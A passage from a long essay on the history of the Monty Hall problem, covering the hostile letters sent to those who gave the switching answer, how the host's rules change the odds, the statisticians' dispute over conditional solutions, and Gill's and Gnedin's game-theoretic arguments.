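People kept rejecting the answer long after it had become standard. Brian Hayes, a science writer, used the puzzle in a book review because he thought the controversy had faded, and then had to defend the answer in American Scientist (2008). One of his readers, David Lippmann, put the prize behind door C and listed eight possible pairs of first and final choices. Four of the eight end at C, so he concluded that the chance of winning is 1/2. But the first choice is C in four of his eight cases, and a player picks C first only one time in three. With the cases weighted correctly, a player who tosses a coin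 to decide does win half the time, but one who always switches wins two times in three.

In January 2011 *Scientific American* printed a short piece by John Allen Paulos, a mathematician at Temple University, about the puzzle. Many readers wrote to say that he had got everything wrong or that they were baffled. The magazine's *Let's make a deal* quotes a retired statistics professor who accused Paulos of "a strange lack of understanding of basic conditional probability", called the article nonsense and asked how the magazine evaluated the papers it received.

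One reader, apparently the same one, sent a calculation in which the player has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 2. Let A be the event that the prize is behind door 1, and B the event that it is not behind door 2. A has probability 1/3 and B has probability 2/3. Since A cannot happen without B, the probability of A given B is 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2.

The arithmetic is right, but B is the wrong event. The player has learned that the host chose to open door 2, not just that door 2 has no prize. If B is instead the event that the host opens door 2, the same formula gives 1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3.

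The magazine's own correction was less careful. It gave B a probability of 1, on the grounds that the host always reveals a door without the prize. This leads to the right answer, but only by changing what B means. Whichever door the host opens is certain to have no prize, but it is not certain beforehand that door 2 has none.

In a letter to the actuaries' magazine *Contingencies*, apparently from 2019, a writer was still disputing the answer. He accepts that the host knows where the prize is and always avoids it, and even imagines a game with 20 doors in which the host opens 18. But he insists that the odds are 50-50, "regardless of what Marilyn vos Savant might say".

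### Why the letters were so rude

Much of the letters' tone probably came from confidence in an argument that seemed too simple to be wrong. People who think they have caught someone in an elementary error often do not check their own work and may see no need to be polite. The best evidence is that men received similar letters for giving the same answer. After Adams corrected himself, a reader told him "You really blew it" and that "any fool" could see the odds were 50-50. Sachs and Smith had written almost the same words to vos Savant. The professor who wrote to *Scientific American* in 2011 was as scornful of Paulos as most of vos Savant's critics had been of her.

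Her standing as a magazine columnist seems to have mattered too. Adams admitted that he had not been paying much attention and had assumed "another instance of carelessness" on her part, so he relied on his low opinion of her instead of checking the answer. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who was then a young professor in Chicago, remembers several colleagues who at first thought that switching made no difference. He sums up the attitude of the time in Computational Complexity's *Monty Hall (1921-2017) and His Problem* (2017) by asking who "this low-brow magazine columnist" was to say otherwise. He was recalling this 27 years later, but the letters fit his account. Smith and Adams both mocked her IQ record, and a professor at Palm Beach Junior College told her that its mathematics department had enjoyed "a good, self-righteous laugh" at her expense.

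The direct evidence of sexism is thinner. Of the twelve critics vos Savant printed in December and February, one mentioned her sex. Don Edwards of Sunriver, Oregon, who gave no title or institution, suggested that "maybe women look at math problems differently than men". In July he wrote again that he still thought she was wrong and that there was "such a thing as female logic". Pinker says that sexism, personal bias and professional jealousy were "certainly" at work, and that an attractive, stylish woman with no letters after her name did not fit most people's idea of a mathematician. He may be right, since a man can be ruder to a woman without mentioning her sex, but apart from Edwards's letters this is conjecture.

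Comparing vos Savant with the men who gave the same answer does not show whether a man in her position would have received fewer rude letters, because those men did not have her readership and IQ record. The letters to Adams and Paulos do show that people could be this rude to a man. Selvin's correspondents told him in 1975 that he was wrong, which contradicts Priceonomics's claim that the puzzle went 15 years "without incident", but he did not describe their tone.

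## How the host's rules change the answer, 1991 onward

In July 1991 Tierney, who was covering the dispute for *The New York Times*, played the puzzle with Monty Hall at Hall's home in Beverly Hills. Hall set up three miniature cardboard doors on the dining-room table, using an ignition key to stand for the car and a package of raisins and a roll of Life Savers for the goats. Tierney won four cars in ten games without switching, then eight in ten games in which he always switched.

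Hall concluded that vos Savant was right. He also supplied the step missing from his 1975 letter to Selvin, that if door 1 still has a 1/3 chance, door 2 must have 2/3. The games were weak evidence. Someone with an even chance in each game would win eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and winning four out of ten would not be unusual.

Hall then read vos Savant's original column carefully and suggested some more games. Tierney picked door 1, and Hall opened it at once and showed him a goat. When Tierney protested that he had not had a chance to switch, Hall replied, "Where does it say I have to let you switch every time?" In the next game Tierney picked door 1 again. This time Hall opened door 3, revealing a goat, and as Tierney was about to switch, offered him $3,000 not to, then $5,000. Tierney switched anyway and got a goat. Hall explained that he had raised the offer to make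 Tierney believe the car was behind door 2. He won the next eight games too, by offering the switch only when Tierney's first pick was the car.

None of this broke the rules printed in *Parade*, which did not require the host to offer the switch. Gardner told Tierney that the problem was "not well-formed" unless the host must always open an empty door and offer the switch. Otherwise, a malevolent host could ensure that switching never won. Diaconis said that, strictly speaking, the question "cannot be answered without knowing the motivation of the host". Hall advised switching if the host has to make the offer, and being wary if he has a choice.

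On the real show, Hall could choose whether to offer the switch. Tierney writes that he usually did not. In his letter to Selvin, Hall had ruled out such trades altogether. Mueser and Granberg say that the show offered the switch on some occasions and not on others, and that much of the tension came from wondering about the host's motives. These accounts disagree about how often contestants could switch, but in none of them did the show follow the standard rules. Hall told Tierney that he offered contestants money to give up their door. After he had opened an empty door, they thought their chance had risen to one in two and refused any amount. He and his colleagues called this "the Henry James treatment", after *The Turn of the Screw*.

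### One formula for different hosts

Two probabilities are enough to describe the difference between Hall's first twenty games and his last ten: *a* is the chance that the host reveals a goat and offers the switch when the player's door has the car, and *b* is the chance that he does so when the player's door has a goat.

Before the host does anything, the odds that the player's door has the car rather than a goat are 1:2. The evidence is that the host has revealed a goat and offered the switch, which has likelihood *a* if the player's door has the car and *b* if it has a goat. Multiplying gives posterior odds of *a*:2*b*. If the player's door has a goat, the host has just revealed the other one, so the car must be behind the remaining door and switching wins. Therefore:

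chance that switching wins = 2*b* / (2*b* + *a*)

Mueser and Granberg give a longer formula, with a separate probability for each door the host might open. It reduces to this one if the host treats the two unchosen doors alike.

The table applies the formula to five hosts. In 300 games, the player first picks the car in 100 and a goat in 200.

| Host | *a* | *b* | Offers to players who picked the car | Offers to players who picked a goat | Switching wins |
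|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 2/3 |
| Hostile: offers only if the player has the car | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Never |
| Helpful: offers only if the player has a goat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 | Always |
| Ignorant: opens one of the other doors without knowing where the car is | 1 | 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Bluffing: always offers if the player has the car, half the time otherwise | 1 | 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |

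The last column covers only the games in which the player sees a goat and is offered the switch, because a player deciding whether to switch needs to know how often switching wins in those games.

Gardner's condition is stronger than necessary. Whenever *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the answer is 2/3. If a host tossed a coin before each game to decide whether to offer the switch, switching would still win two times in three, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the player's door. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* allows for this by assuming that the host reveals a goat either in every game or at random.

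The formula also shows that switching is better than staying as long as *b* is more than half of *a*. Switching loses its advantage only if the host is at least twice as likely to make the offer to a player who has the car as to one who has a goat. Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty*, an article about vaguely worded probability puzzles, ends with a host who opens a door for 75% of the players who picked a goat and 25% of those who picked the car. In 300 games, he makes 150 offers to the first group and 25 to the second, so switching wins 150 times out of 175, or 6/7.

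### Hosts who want the player to lose, or to win

In his last ten games Hall was a hostile host, offering the switch only to players who had picked the car. A player who knew that would have refused every offer. Adams wrote in The Straight Dope that nobody would switch under such a rule, so a real host could not keep using it. He thought Hall would probably bluff by sometimes making the offer to players who had picked wrong, and calculated that if Hall did so for half of them, the two remaining doors would be equally likely to hide the car.

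This bluff does not increase the number of cars a sensible player wins. Over 300 games, a player who always stays wins 100 cars. A player who accepts every offer also wins 100, losing the 100 games in which the first pick was the car, winning the 100 in which the host was bluffing, and getting a goat in the 100 in which the host makes no offer. No host can do better against a sensible player, because someone who always stays wins a third of all games whatever the host does.

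Mueser and Granberg analyse the contest as a game between opponents and look for its Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the contestant stays when the host reveals a goat behind another door. If the contestant had any tendency to switch, the host's best reply would be to make the offer only to contestants who had picked the car, and then switching would always lose. The host, by contrast, can bluff as often as he likes, provided he is at least as likely to open a given door when the contestant has the car as when the car is behind the other unchosen door. This keeps *a* at or above 2*b*, so switching never wins more than half the time. Adams's host bluffs as often as this condition allows.

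Mueser and Granberg use a story from *Guys and Dolls*, which Nalebuff had used in 1988, to illustrate the danger of betting against someone who knows more than you do. A gambler's father warns him that if he takes a stranger's bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a new deck and squirt cider in his ear, he will end up with cider in his ear. The stranger would not offer the bet unless he knew he would win, and a hostile host's offer to switch is suspicious for the same reason.

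A host might also want the player to win. *The Monty Hall Controversy*, an appendix to a set of university course notes, suggests that big winners might bring in more money for the show than the prizes cost. Such a host would offer the switch only to players who had picked a goat. Those players should switch, and a player who gets no offer can conclude that the first pick was right. A player who understands what the host is doing can win the car every time.

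### The ignorant host

The case of the ignorant host, who has no motive, is the hardest to accept. Rosenthal calls this version the Monty Fall problem. After the player has picked a door, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes open one of the others, which "just happens not to contain the car". The player sees two closed doors and a goat, as in the standard game, but switching wins only half the time.

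Suppose again that there are 300 games and the player always picks door 1. In 100 of them the car is behind door 1, so the host reveals a goat whichever door he falls against. In the other 200 the car is behind door 2 or door 3, and he reveals the car in about 100 and a goat in about 100. The player therefore sees a goat in about 200 games, and switching wins about 100 of them.

Under the standard rules, the host reveals a goat in all 300 games. The extra 100 are games in which a host choosing at random would have revealed the car, and switching wins all of them. Weiner shows the connection by counting six equally likely cases, a method suggested by a reader named Patrick LoPresti. The car can be behind any of three doors, and a host who chooses at random can open either of the two doors the player didn't pick. He reveals the car in two of the six cases, and switching wins in two of the other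 four. Weiner then imagines that a host who is about to reveal the car opens the other door instead. In those two cases the host now reveals a goat and switching wins, so switching wins in four of the six cases.

The host's knowledge affects what the player can infer from seeing a goat, not where the car is. With a host who doesn't know where the car is, a goat is certain to appear if the car is behind door 1, but has only an even chance of appearing if it isn't. Seeing a goat therefore raises the probability that the car is behind door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. With a standard host, a goat appears either way, so seeing one leaves that probability at 1/3.

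For this host, ruling out door 3 and rescaling the probabilities of the other two doors gives the right answer. Rosenthal takes it as given that the host fell against door 3 and calculates the probability that it would have no car behind it, which is 1, 1 or 0 if the car is behind door 1, 2 or 3 respectively. Fallis and Lewis, who call their version Random Monty, also include the chance that the host would choose door 3, and get 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Under both calculations, the car remains equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2.

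The reasoning about the ignorant host also applies to Adams's question about a lottery. Ten thousand people, including you, buy scratch-off tickets for a car, and 9,998 of them find that they have lost. Adams asked whether you should pay the other remaining ticket-holder to swap. You should not, because unlike in vos Savant's similar example of a million doors, nobody used knowledge of the winning ticket to decide who would scratch first. Only two such lotteries in 10,000 would get that far without a winner, and in those two your ticket is as likely to win as the other one.

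Rosenthal devised the Monty Fall to test a popular explanation of the standard game, which says that the first door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and that this chance must still be 1/3 because the player already knew the host would open another door without the car. He calls this the "Shaky Solution" because it gives the correct answer but fails for slight variations of the puzzle. As he words it, the explanation does not strictly apply to the Monty Fall, because the player did not know the host would reveal a goat. But people often shorten it to the claim that nothing the host does can change the first door's chance. The Monty Fall disproves that claim, since the chance rises to 1/2 when the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally reveals a goat.

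Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, argues that Rosenthal has misidentified the crucial assumption, and that the Monty Fall problem is logically equivalent to the original. Rosenthal's story, like the question in *Parade*, does describe only one occasion. If the host were guaranteed to fall against a door with a goat, *b* would be 1 and switching would win two times in three. But an accident with a banana peel is hard to read that way, and Rosenthal's calculation clearly assumes that the host could have revealed the car.

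In the Monty Crawl, the third problem in Rosenthal's title, the host is so tired that he opens the lower-numbered door whenever he has a choice. He always reveals a goat, so always switching still wins two-thirds of all games, but the chance that switching wins a particular game depends on which door he opened. Statisticians had a separate dispute about this complication.

### Does the ambiguity excuse the critics?

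Skeptic takes roughly the view that, if the printed question has no single answer, the people who wrote to vos Savant may not have been wrong. It grants that her answer is right under the usual rules, but blames much of the pushback on vague wording. It proposes a clearer version, which states that the host always opens a door with a goat and then offers the switch. Many people who were baffled by the puzzle, it says, understand the answer once they know the host's policy.

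Vos Savant admitted to Tierney that her original statement was ambiguous, but she thought the missing assumption was minor and that her later columns should have made it obvious. She said of her critics, "I wouldn't have minded if they had raised that objection", because it would have meant they understood the problem. As Fallis and Lewis note, she wrote in 1991 that few of them had raised it. She later said she had personally read nearly 3,000 of the letters.

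The letters vos Savant printed support this, as do Adams's columns. Adams noticed only after a reader had corrected him that the host was not required to open a door. Weiner did raise this objection but never disputed vos Savant's arithmetic.

The answer 1/2 is itself a reason for doubt. Someone who suspected a hostile host should have said that switching loses, and someone who had no idea what rules the host followed should have said that the question could not be answered. The chance is exactly 1/2 only if *a* is exactly twice *b*. A host who did not know where the car was would meet that condition, but the host in the question does know.

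A better test is to state the rules and see whether people still say 1/2. Mueser and Granberg did this with 328 undergraduates, who took part for extra credit in an introductory economics course. Each student answered four written problems and received no feedback. The researchers used three wordings and gave each student only one of them throughout:

- In the Standard wording, the host announces before the player picks that he will open one of the other doors to reveal a goat and then let the player choose again. It closely follows a box that the *Times* printed with Tierney's article.
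- In the Ambiguous wording, as in *Parade*, the host simply opens a door, reveals a goat and offers the switch.
- In the Random wording, the host announces that he will open any of the three doors at random, and he happens to open door 3, which has a goat.

Under the Random wording, the host might have opened the player's own door. The probability that he opens another door and reveals a goat is 2/3 if the player has the car and 1/3 if not, so the formula again gives 1/2.

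Among students who first saw the Standard wording, which doesn't mention the host's motives, 19% chose to switch, compared with 11% for the Ambiguous wording and 18% for the Random wording. Each group had only a little over 50 students, so these differences could be due to chance. About 80% of the students gave staying and switching a 1/2 chance each. At most one of the 54 students who had the Standard wording said that switching wins two times in three.

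The Standard wording requires the host to reveal a goat and offer a switch in every game, which is the rule that Gardner and Hall found missing. It does not say how he chooses between two goats, so a very strict reader could still object. Adding the rule made almost no difference to the students' answers, so vague wording cannot be the main reason people say 1/2, although these students were not the mathematicians who wrote to *Parade*.

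The ambiguity did matter to some of them later in the questionnaire. After the first problem, Mueser and Granberg told students that the host wanted either to reduce or to increase the player's chance of winning. In some problems the host also offered an extra $100 for switching. The table gives the percentage who switched.

| Wording | First problem, no motive given | Host wants player to lose | Host wants player to win | Wants player to lose, offers $100 | Wants player to win, offers $100 |
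|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 32% | 28% | 56% | 78% |
| Ambiguous | 11% | 11% | 30% | 33% | 67% |
| Random | 18% | 27% | 29% | 46% | 79% |

Students switched more often on later problems whatever the wording, so the first column is not directly comparable with the others. Without the money, the host's motive had a clear effect only under the Ambiguous wording, where 11% switched if he was hostile and 30% if he was helpful. People ought to respond this way, because the other two wordings fix what the host does, so his motive can't affect the result. Mueser and Granberg estimate that about a fifth of the students took account of the difference, at least implicitly. Most of the rest stayed whatever the problem said.

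The $100 offer made the host's motive matter under all three wordings, because none of the stated rules covered it and a host could make or withhold it depending on where the car was. Students seem to have recognised this. Under the Ambiguous wording, they rated switching on average about 14 percentage points less likely to win than staying when a hostile host offered the money, and 23 points more likely when a helpful host did.

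Mueser and Granberg suggest that people approach the puzzle with habits that work well elsewhere. When a knowledgeable opponent offers a deal, refusing is often wise. When information comes from a neutral source, two equally likely options usually stay equally likely. About a quarter of the students who named a similar real-life decision mentioned changing an answer in a multiple-choice exam, where nobody rules out an option because of what the student has marked. These habits may explain why a sensible person would stay, and even why the chances look equal. But under the Standard wording, the host has promised to reveal a goat whatever the player picks, so 1/2 is still wrong.

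## The statisticians' dispute over the right proof, 1991 to 2011

In *Let's Make a Deal* (1991), the statisticians Morgan, Chaganty, Dahiya and Doviak argued that vos Savant was right to advise switching but gave the wrong reason. Their new objection was that even a host who always reveals a goat and always offers the switch may have a favourite door, in which case the player may learn something extra about where the car is from the door the host opens. Their article appeared in *The American Statistician*, which had printed Selvin's letters 16 years earlier. The physicist Martin Hogbin reports in *Morgan Criticism*, a page he wrote against the article, that they called her solution and several others "false".

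The statisticians agreed that the contestant should switch but disagreed about what a proof has to establish. The unconditional solution shows that a player who always switches wins two-thirds of all games. The conditional solution finds the chance that switching wins for a player who has picked door 1 and seen the host open door 3. Morgan and colleagues held that only the conditional solution answers the question in *Parade*, because the player there has already seen the host open a particular door.

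### A host with a favourite door

Let *q* be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the player has picked door 1 and the car is behind door 1. Under the standard rules, *q* is 1/2. Morgan and colleagues still assumed that the car was equally likely to be behind each of the three doors, but they let *q* take any value from 0 to 1.

The likelihood that the host opens door 3 is now *q* if the car is behind door 1, 1 if it is behind door 2, and 0 if it is behind door 3. The prior odds are 1:1:1, so the posterior odds are *q*:1:0, and therefore:

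chance that switching wins, given that the host opened door 3 = 1 / (1 + *q*)

Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2018), in *Monty Hall problem revisited once more*, explain the two extreme values of *q*. When *q* is 0, the host opens door 3 only if he has no choice, so opening it reveals that the car is behind door 2. When *q* is 1, he opens door 3 whenever he can, so the player learns only that there is a goat behind it, and switching wins half the time.

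If the host opens door 2 instead, the same method gives 1/(2 − *q*). The table shows the results of 300 games in which the player picks door 1.

| *q* | Games in which the host opens door 3 | Of these, switching wins | Games in which he opens door 2 | Of these, switching wins | Total won by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 (all) | 200 | 100 (1/2) | 200 of 300 |
| 1/2 | 150 | 100 (2/3) | 150 | 100 (2/3) | 200 of 300 |
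| 1 | 200 | 100 (1/2) | 100 | 100 (all) | 200 of 300 |

Switching wins the 100 games with the car behind door 2 and the 100 with the car behind door 3, and the host has no choice in any of them. His preference affects only the 100 games with the car behind door 1, which switching loses anyway. It determines whether those losses come with door 2 or door 3 open. Rosenthal's exhausted host, who opens the lower-numbered door when he can, is the case where *q* is 0.

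This result shows what vos Savant's shell game left out. Gill divides what the player learns into two parts. The first is that the host has revealed a goat behind one of the other two doors. This was certain to happen, so the odds against door 1 stay at 2:1. The second is that the open door is door 3. If the car is not behind door 1, it is equally likely to be behind door 2 or door 3, so the host opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability *q*. Learning which door he opened therefore leaves the odds against door 1 unchanged only if *q* is 1/2.

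Vos Savant's count of three cases proves only that switching wins two-thirds of all games. Fallis and Lewis, who have revived the charge that the right answer was being given for the wrong reason, list more than a dozen authors and websites that use this kind of count, without further argument, to advise a player who is looking at an open door. In one of their counterexamples, the latch on door 2 is stiff, so the host avoids that door unless he has to open it. If he opens door 3, switching neither helps nor hurts the player. Switching can never hurt, because the chance of winning by switching is 1/(1 + *q*), which is at least 1/2 since *q* cannot be more than 1.

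Their other, more damaging counterexample gives the two unchosen doors unequal chances of hiding the car. Suppose that, out of 300 games, the car is behind door 1 in 100, door 2 in 25 and door 3 in 175, and that the host chooses at random when he can open either door. A player who picks door 1 and always switches still wins 200 games. But the host opens door 3 in 75 games, and in 50 of those the car is behind door 1, so a player who knew these figures and saw door 3 open ought to stay. The unconditional solution is still correct here, but it would mislead anyone who took it as advice on what to do when the host opens door 3.

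### What the question was asking

*The American Statistician* printed the article with a comment by Richard Seymann, who wrote that "there can be no single correct solution to any problem" unless the questioner's intent is clear. Hogbin, who quotes the comment, reads it as polite criticism of the article, though he admits that Seymann never said outright that its authors had answered the wrong question.

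Vos Savant replied in an angry letter to the journal, repeating that nearly all her critics had understood the intended scenario. Morgan and colleagues answered that she had still not dealt with their main point. They were right, since a reader can understand that the host always reveals a goat without having a view on how he chooses between two goats. But Hogbin points out that her correspondents were arguing that the probability was 1/2 rather than 2/3, and that none of them thought it mattered which door the host opened.

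In 1992 William Bell proposed a way to reconcile the two solutions. If the host favours neither door, then by symmetry switching has the same chance of winning whether he opens door 2 or door 3. Those two chances average 2/3, so each is 2/3. Bell thought this was intuitively obvious and that the longer calculation would appeal only to statisticians. Gill says that Morgan and colleagues had used the same argument in their reply to Seymann. By 1992 both sides therefore had a proof that turns the unconditional solution into the conditional one in about two sentences, but they still disagreed about whether a solution could leave those sentences out.

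In the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1992, the mathematician Leonard Gillman argued that vos Savant had solved a different game from the one her readers had been asked about. Coutinho and colleagues describe the two games he distinguished. In Game I, which the readers had been asked about, the host opens a door and the player then decides whether to switch, so the answer depends on the host's preference, *q*. In Game II, which Gillman said vos Savant had solved, the player must announce the decision before the host opens a door. The host's preference then doesn't help the player, and switching wins two times in three whatever *q* is.

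Coutinho and colleagues call this unfair because they think she clearly had Game I in mind, with a host who has no preference. Gill finds that no single version of the problem fits all her explanations and suspects that the difference did not interest her much. Gill's view seems closer to the truth. Her printed question puts the player in front of an open door, as in Game I, but her classroom experiment compared total wins, which would have been the same on average even if the student host had always lifted the left-hand cup when he could.

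Some of the argument was about the word "say". In *Parade* the player picks "a door, say No. 1", and the host opens "another door, say No. 3", which makes the numbers sound like examples. Hogbin noticed that Morgan and colleagues left "say" out both times when they quoted the question, which made door 3 part of the problem. He argued that Whitaker must have wanted to know whether contestants in general should switch.

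In 2010 Morgan and colleagues published part of Whitaker's own letter, which makes the argument about "say" look rather pointless. The extract that Gill reproduces does not mention door numbers. Statisticians had spent two decades analysing vos Savant's wording, not Whitaker's. Whitaker had considered two situations, depending on "whether or not Monty knows what's behind the doors", and had found that switching helps in one and makes no difference in the other. He had apparently already understood that the host's ignorance changes the answer.

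### The mistake in the 1991 article

A contestant would not normally know *q*. Morgan and colleagues considered a player who thinks that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and they averaged 1/(1 + *q*) over those values. The result is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. Nearly twenty years later, Hogbin and Nijdam (2010), in *Letter to the Editor*, corrected the answer to 2/3.

A simpler case shows the mistake. Suppose the player is equally likely to meet either of two hosts. The first never opens door 3 if he can avoid it (*q* = 0), and the second always opens it if he can (*q* = 1). Once door 3 is open, switching wins every time against the first host and half the time against the second. The average of those two chances is 3/4. But over 300 games with each host, the first opens door 3 in 100 games and the second in 200, so a player who sees door 3 open is twice as likely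 to be facing the second. Switching wins 100 games against each host, or 200 of the 300 games in which door 3 is opened.

The same correction applies when *q* can take any value. A host with preference *q* opens door 3 with probability (1 + *q*)/3, so once door 3 is open, the player should weight each value of *q* in proportion to 1 + *q*. Multiplying the chance of winning by switching, 1/(1 + *q*), by this weight gives 1 for every *q*. The average weight is 3/2, so the overall chance of winning by switching is 1 ÷ (3/2) = 2/3.

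Hogbin remarks that symmetry alone should have ruled out 0.693. The player has no reason to think the host prefers one door to the other, so the chance of winning by switching would also have to be 0.693 when he opens door 2. Switching would then win 69.3% of all games, which is impossible because it wins exactly two-thirds of them whatever the host prefers. Bertrand used a similar check in 1889.

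Hogbin found the mistake astounding because Morgan and colleagues had criticised others for ignoring the number on the open door. They themselves had used that number to revise the probabilities of where the car was but not of which host the player was facing. Gill confirms that Morgan and colleagues acknowledged the error.

The correction also weakens the original complaint. Hogbin notes that the answer is 2/3 for any spread of possible values of *q* that averages 1/2. A player who has no idea which door the host favours therefore has the same 2/3 chance of winning by switching as one who knows he has no favourite. The formula 1/(1 + *q*) gives a different answer only if the player has reason to think the host favours one door, perhaps from watching earlier programmes.

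### Gill's four propositions

Richard Gill, a statistician at Leiden University, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong question. In vos Savant's rewording, Whitaker asked what to do, not what the probability was. Gill set out four results that support switching, each with its own assumptions. In all four, the host must reveal a goat and offer the switch.

| Proposition | What it assumes | What follows |
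|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first pick has a 1/3 chance of being the car | Always switching wins 2/3 of the time |
| 2 | The car is equally likely to be behind each door | Whichever door the host opens, switching wins at least half the time, and no strategy wins more than 2/3 overall |
| 3 | The car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the host chooses at random between two goats | Whichever door the host opens, switching wins exactly 2/3 of the time |
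| 4 | The player wants the car, the host wants to keep it, and both can make random choices | The player can guarantee a 2/3 chance, and the host can prevent anything better |

Proposition 1 is the unconditional solution, and Proposition 3 is the conditional one found in textbooks. Proposition 2, which Gill credits to Morgan and colleagues, gets much less attention, although it is enough to show whether the player should switch if the car's position is random. That assumption is essential. In the example with the car behind door 2 in only 25 of 300 games, Proposition 1 still applied to a player who picked door 1, but switching was a mistake when door 3 was open.

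The claim that no strategy can win more than 2/3 overall is harder to prove without algebra. A player might try to do better by staying when the host opens one door and switching when he opens the other. Gill called a short proof that this cannot work the "Holy Grail" of Monty Hall studies, and he eventually learned one from a Wikipedia editor. Suppose the player picks door 1, and the host tosses a possibly biased coin in advance to decide which door he will open if the car is behind it. If the player is then shown the result of the toss, this extra information cannot make a sensible player do worse.

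If the coin has chosen door 3, the host will open door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the two are equally likely when he does, and the player loses nothing by switching. If the coin has chosen door 2 and the host opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2, so the player should switch. The same reasoning applies when he opens door 2. Even a player who has seen the coin therefore cannot do better than always switching, which wins two-thirds of the time, and neither can a player who has not seen it.

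Gill thinks Proposition 4 gives the best reason to switch. He does not regard any of the first three as mathematically stronger than the others, because a stronger assumption gives a stronger conclusion but applies to fewer games.

### Choosing a strategy before the show

Proposition 4 treats the puzzle as a contest in which whatever one side wins, the other loses. The player's minimax strategy, the one with the best guarantee against anything the opponent might do, is to pick the first door at random and then switch. Wherever the staff put the car, a random pick finds it one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. This holds even if they always use door 2 or the host has a favourite door.

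Proposition 2 shows that the host can also keep the player from winning more than two-thirds of the time, if the car's position is random and he chooses at random between two goats. The player can guarantee a 2/3 chance of winning and the host can prevent a higher one, so mathematicians call 2/3 the value of the game. Mueser and Granberg analysed a different game, in which the host could withhold the offer to switch and the player did best to stay.

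Gill advises a future contestant to choose a door number at home with a fair die, pick that door on the show and then switch. This strategy requires no beliefs about the staff or the host. He admits that it means rewording the question to begin before the show. This is a limitation because the player in *Parade* has already picked door 1. If the player picked it as a lucky number, the guarantee does not apply, and the player has to assume something about where the staff put the car.

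In *The Monty Hall Problem: Switching is Forced by the Strategic Thinking*, Gnedin (2011) goes further and argues against staying without using probability at all. Compare three plans:

| Plan | Wins if the car is behind |
|---|---|
| A: pick door 1 and stay | Door 1 |
| B: pick door 1 and switch | Door 2 or door 3 |
| C: pick door 2 and switch | Door 1 or door 3 |

Plan C wins whenever plan A does, and it also wins if the car is behind door 3. Game theorists say C dominates A. Someone who wants to bet on door 1 should therefore pick a different door and switch, which covers door 1 and one other door.

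Plans that mix staying and switching do no better. Suppose a player intends to pick door 2, stay if the host opens door 3, and switch if he opens door 1. If the car is behind door 1, the host has to open door 3, and the player stays and loses. Picking door 1 and always switching loses only if the car is behind door 1, so it does at least as well in every case. Gnedin lists all twelve plans and finds that the nine that include any staying can be eliminated in this way.

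The three plans that remain differ only in the first pick. If the player knows that some doors are more likely than others to hide the car, the best choice is to pick the least likely door and switch. In the example where the car is behind door 2 in 25 of 300 games, picking door 2 and switching would win the other 275. Gnedin also shows that the player has only one minimax strategy, which is to pick at random and always switch, while the host has many, because he can have any door preference as long as he places the car at random.

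This is probably the best answer to anyone who distrusts the probabilities, but it shows only that nobody should arrive at the studio planning to stay. It does not show that a player who has already picked door 1 should switch, because plan C is no longer available. That player has to choose between A and B, and neither dominates the other. A wins if the car is behind door 1 and B wins if it is not, so the choice depends on how likely each is.

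### Whether the textbook assumptions are fair

Gill mainly criticises introductory textbooks. He says a textbook writer wants an exercise in conditional probability, finds that the question does not supply enough probabilities, and assumes the missing ones are equal so that the method works. Gill calls this "solution driven science". He complains that hardly any author explains why the player must calculate a conditional probability at all. He also blames the habit of assuming convenient distributions for disasters outside the classroom, including the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. The comparison is severe for a puzzle, especially as many textbooks do state their assumptions, but he was writing for statisticians who advise real clients.

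The defence of the textbooks, which Gill sets out fairly but does not adopt, depends on what a probability is. For a subjectivist, a probability describes what a person knows. The player knows nothing that distinguishes one door from another, and renumbering the doors would change nothing, so equal probabilities accurately describe the player's ignorance. The chance of winning by switching is then 2/3 both before and after the host opens door 3, with no need for a separate calculation. However, this 2/3 describes the player's beliefs and does not predict how often switching would win over many games in which the host opened door 3.

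For a frequentist, who takes a probability to be a fact about how often something happens, ignorance does not justify any particular value of *q*. Such a player cannot say what the chance of winning by switching is once door 3 is open. But if the car's position is known to be random, Proposition 2 shows that switching is never worse than staying, so the player can decide without knowing *q*. *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* gives the same advice by comparing only the likelihoods, which are 1 for door 2 and *q* for door 1.

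Hogbin accused Morgan and colleagues of treating two omissions in the question inconsistently. The question does not say how the staff place the car or how the host chooses between two goats. Morgan and colleagues assumed, without making it clear, that the car was equally likely to be behind each door. But they refused to assume that the host was equally likely to choose either goat, even though Selvin had stated in the same journal that his host chose at random. A reader who made neither assumption could not answer the question, since the car might always be behind door 1.

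Gill gives a reasonable reply. The programme has a good reason to randomise the car's position, because contestants could otherwise learn to predict it, whereas the host may choose between two goats on the spur of the moment. This is plausible for a television studio, but the question in *Parade* does not include these details. Gill's reply therefore supports studying the case of an unknown *q*, but it does not show that everyone else's solution is false.

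The dispute then moved to Wikipedia, where editors argued for years about which solution to present as complete. Gill, who learned from them much of what he wrote, called the two camps simplists and conditionalists and compared their quarrel to a religious war. By May 2011 the dispute had reached Wikipedia's arbitration process.

Hogbin and Nijdam wrote their letter together but were on opposite sides of the dispute. In March 2010, on Wikipedia's *Talk:Monty Hall problem/Arguments/Archive 7* (2010), Hogbin compared the puzzle to a shape whose sides are all equal, so that measuring one side gives the length of every other. Nijdam replied that someone who wants the length of AB cannot just report that BC is 10, but must add that AB equals BC. The unconditional solution omits a similarly short step, which is that switching has the same chance of winning whether the host opens door 2 or door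 3.

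## What the player has learned, and whether the answer holds for one game: the philosophical debate, 1982 to 2010

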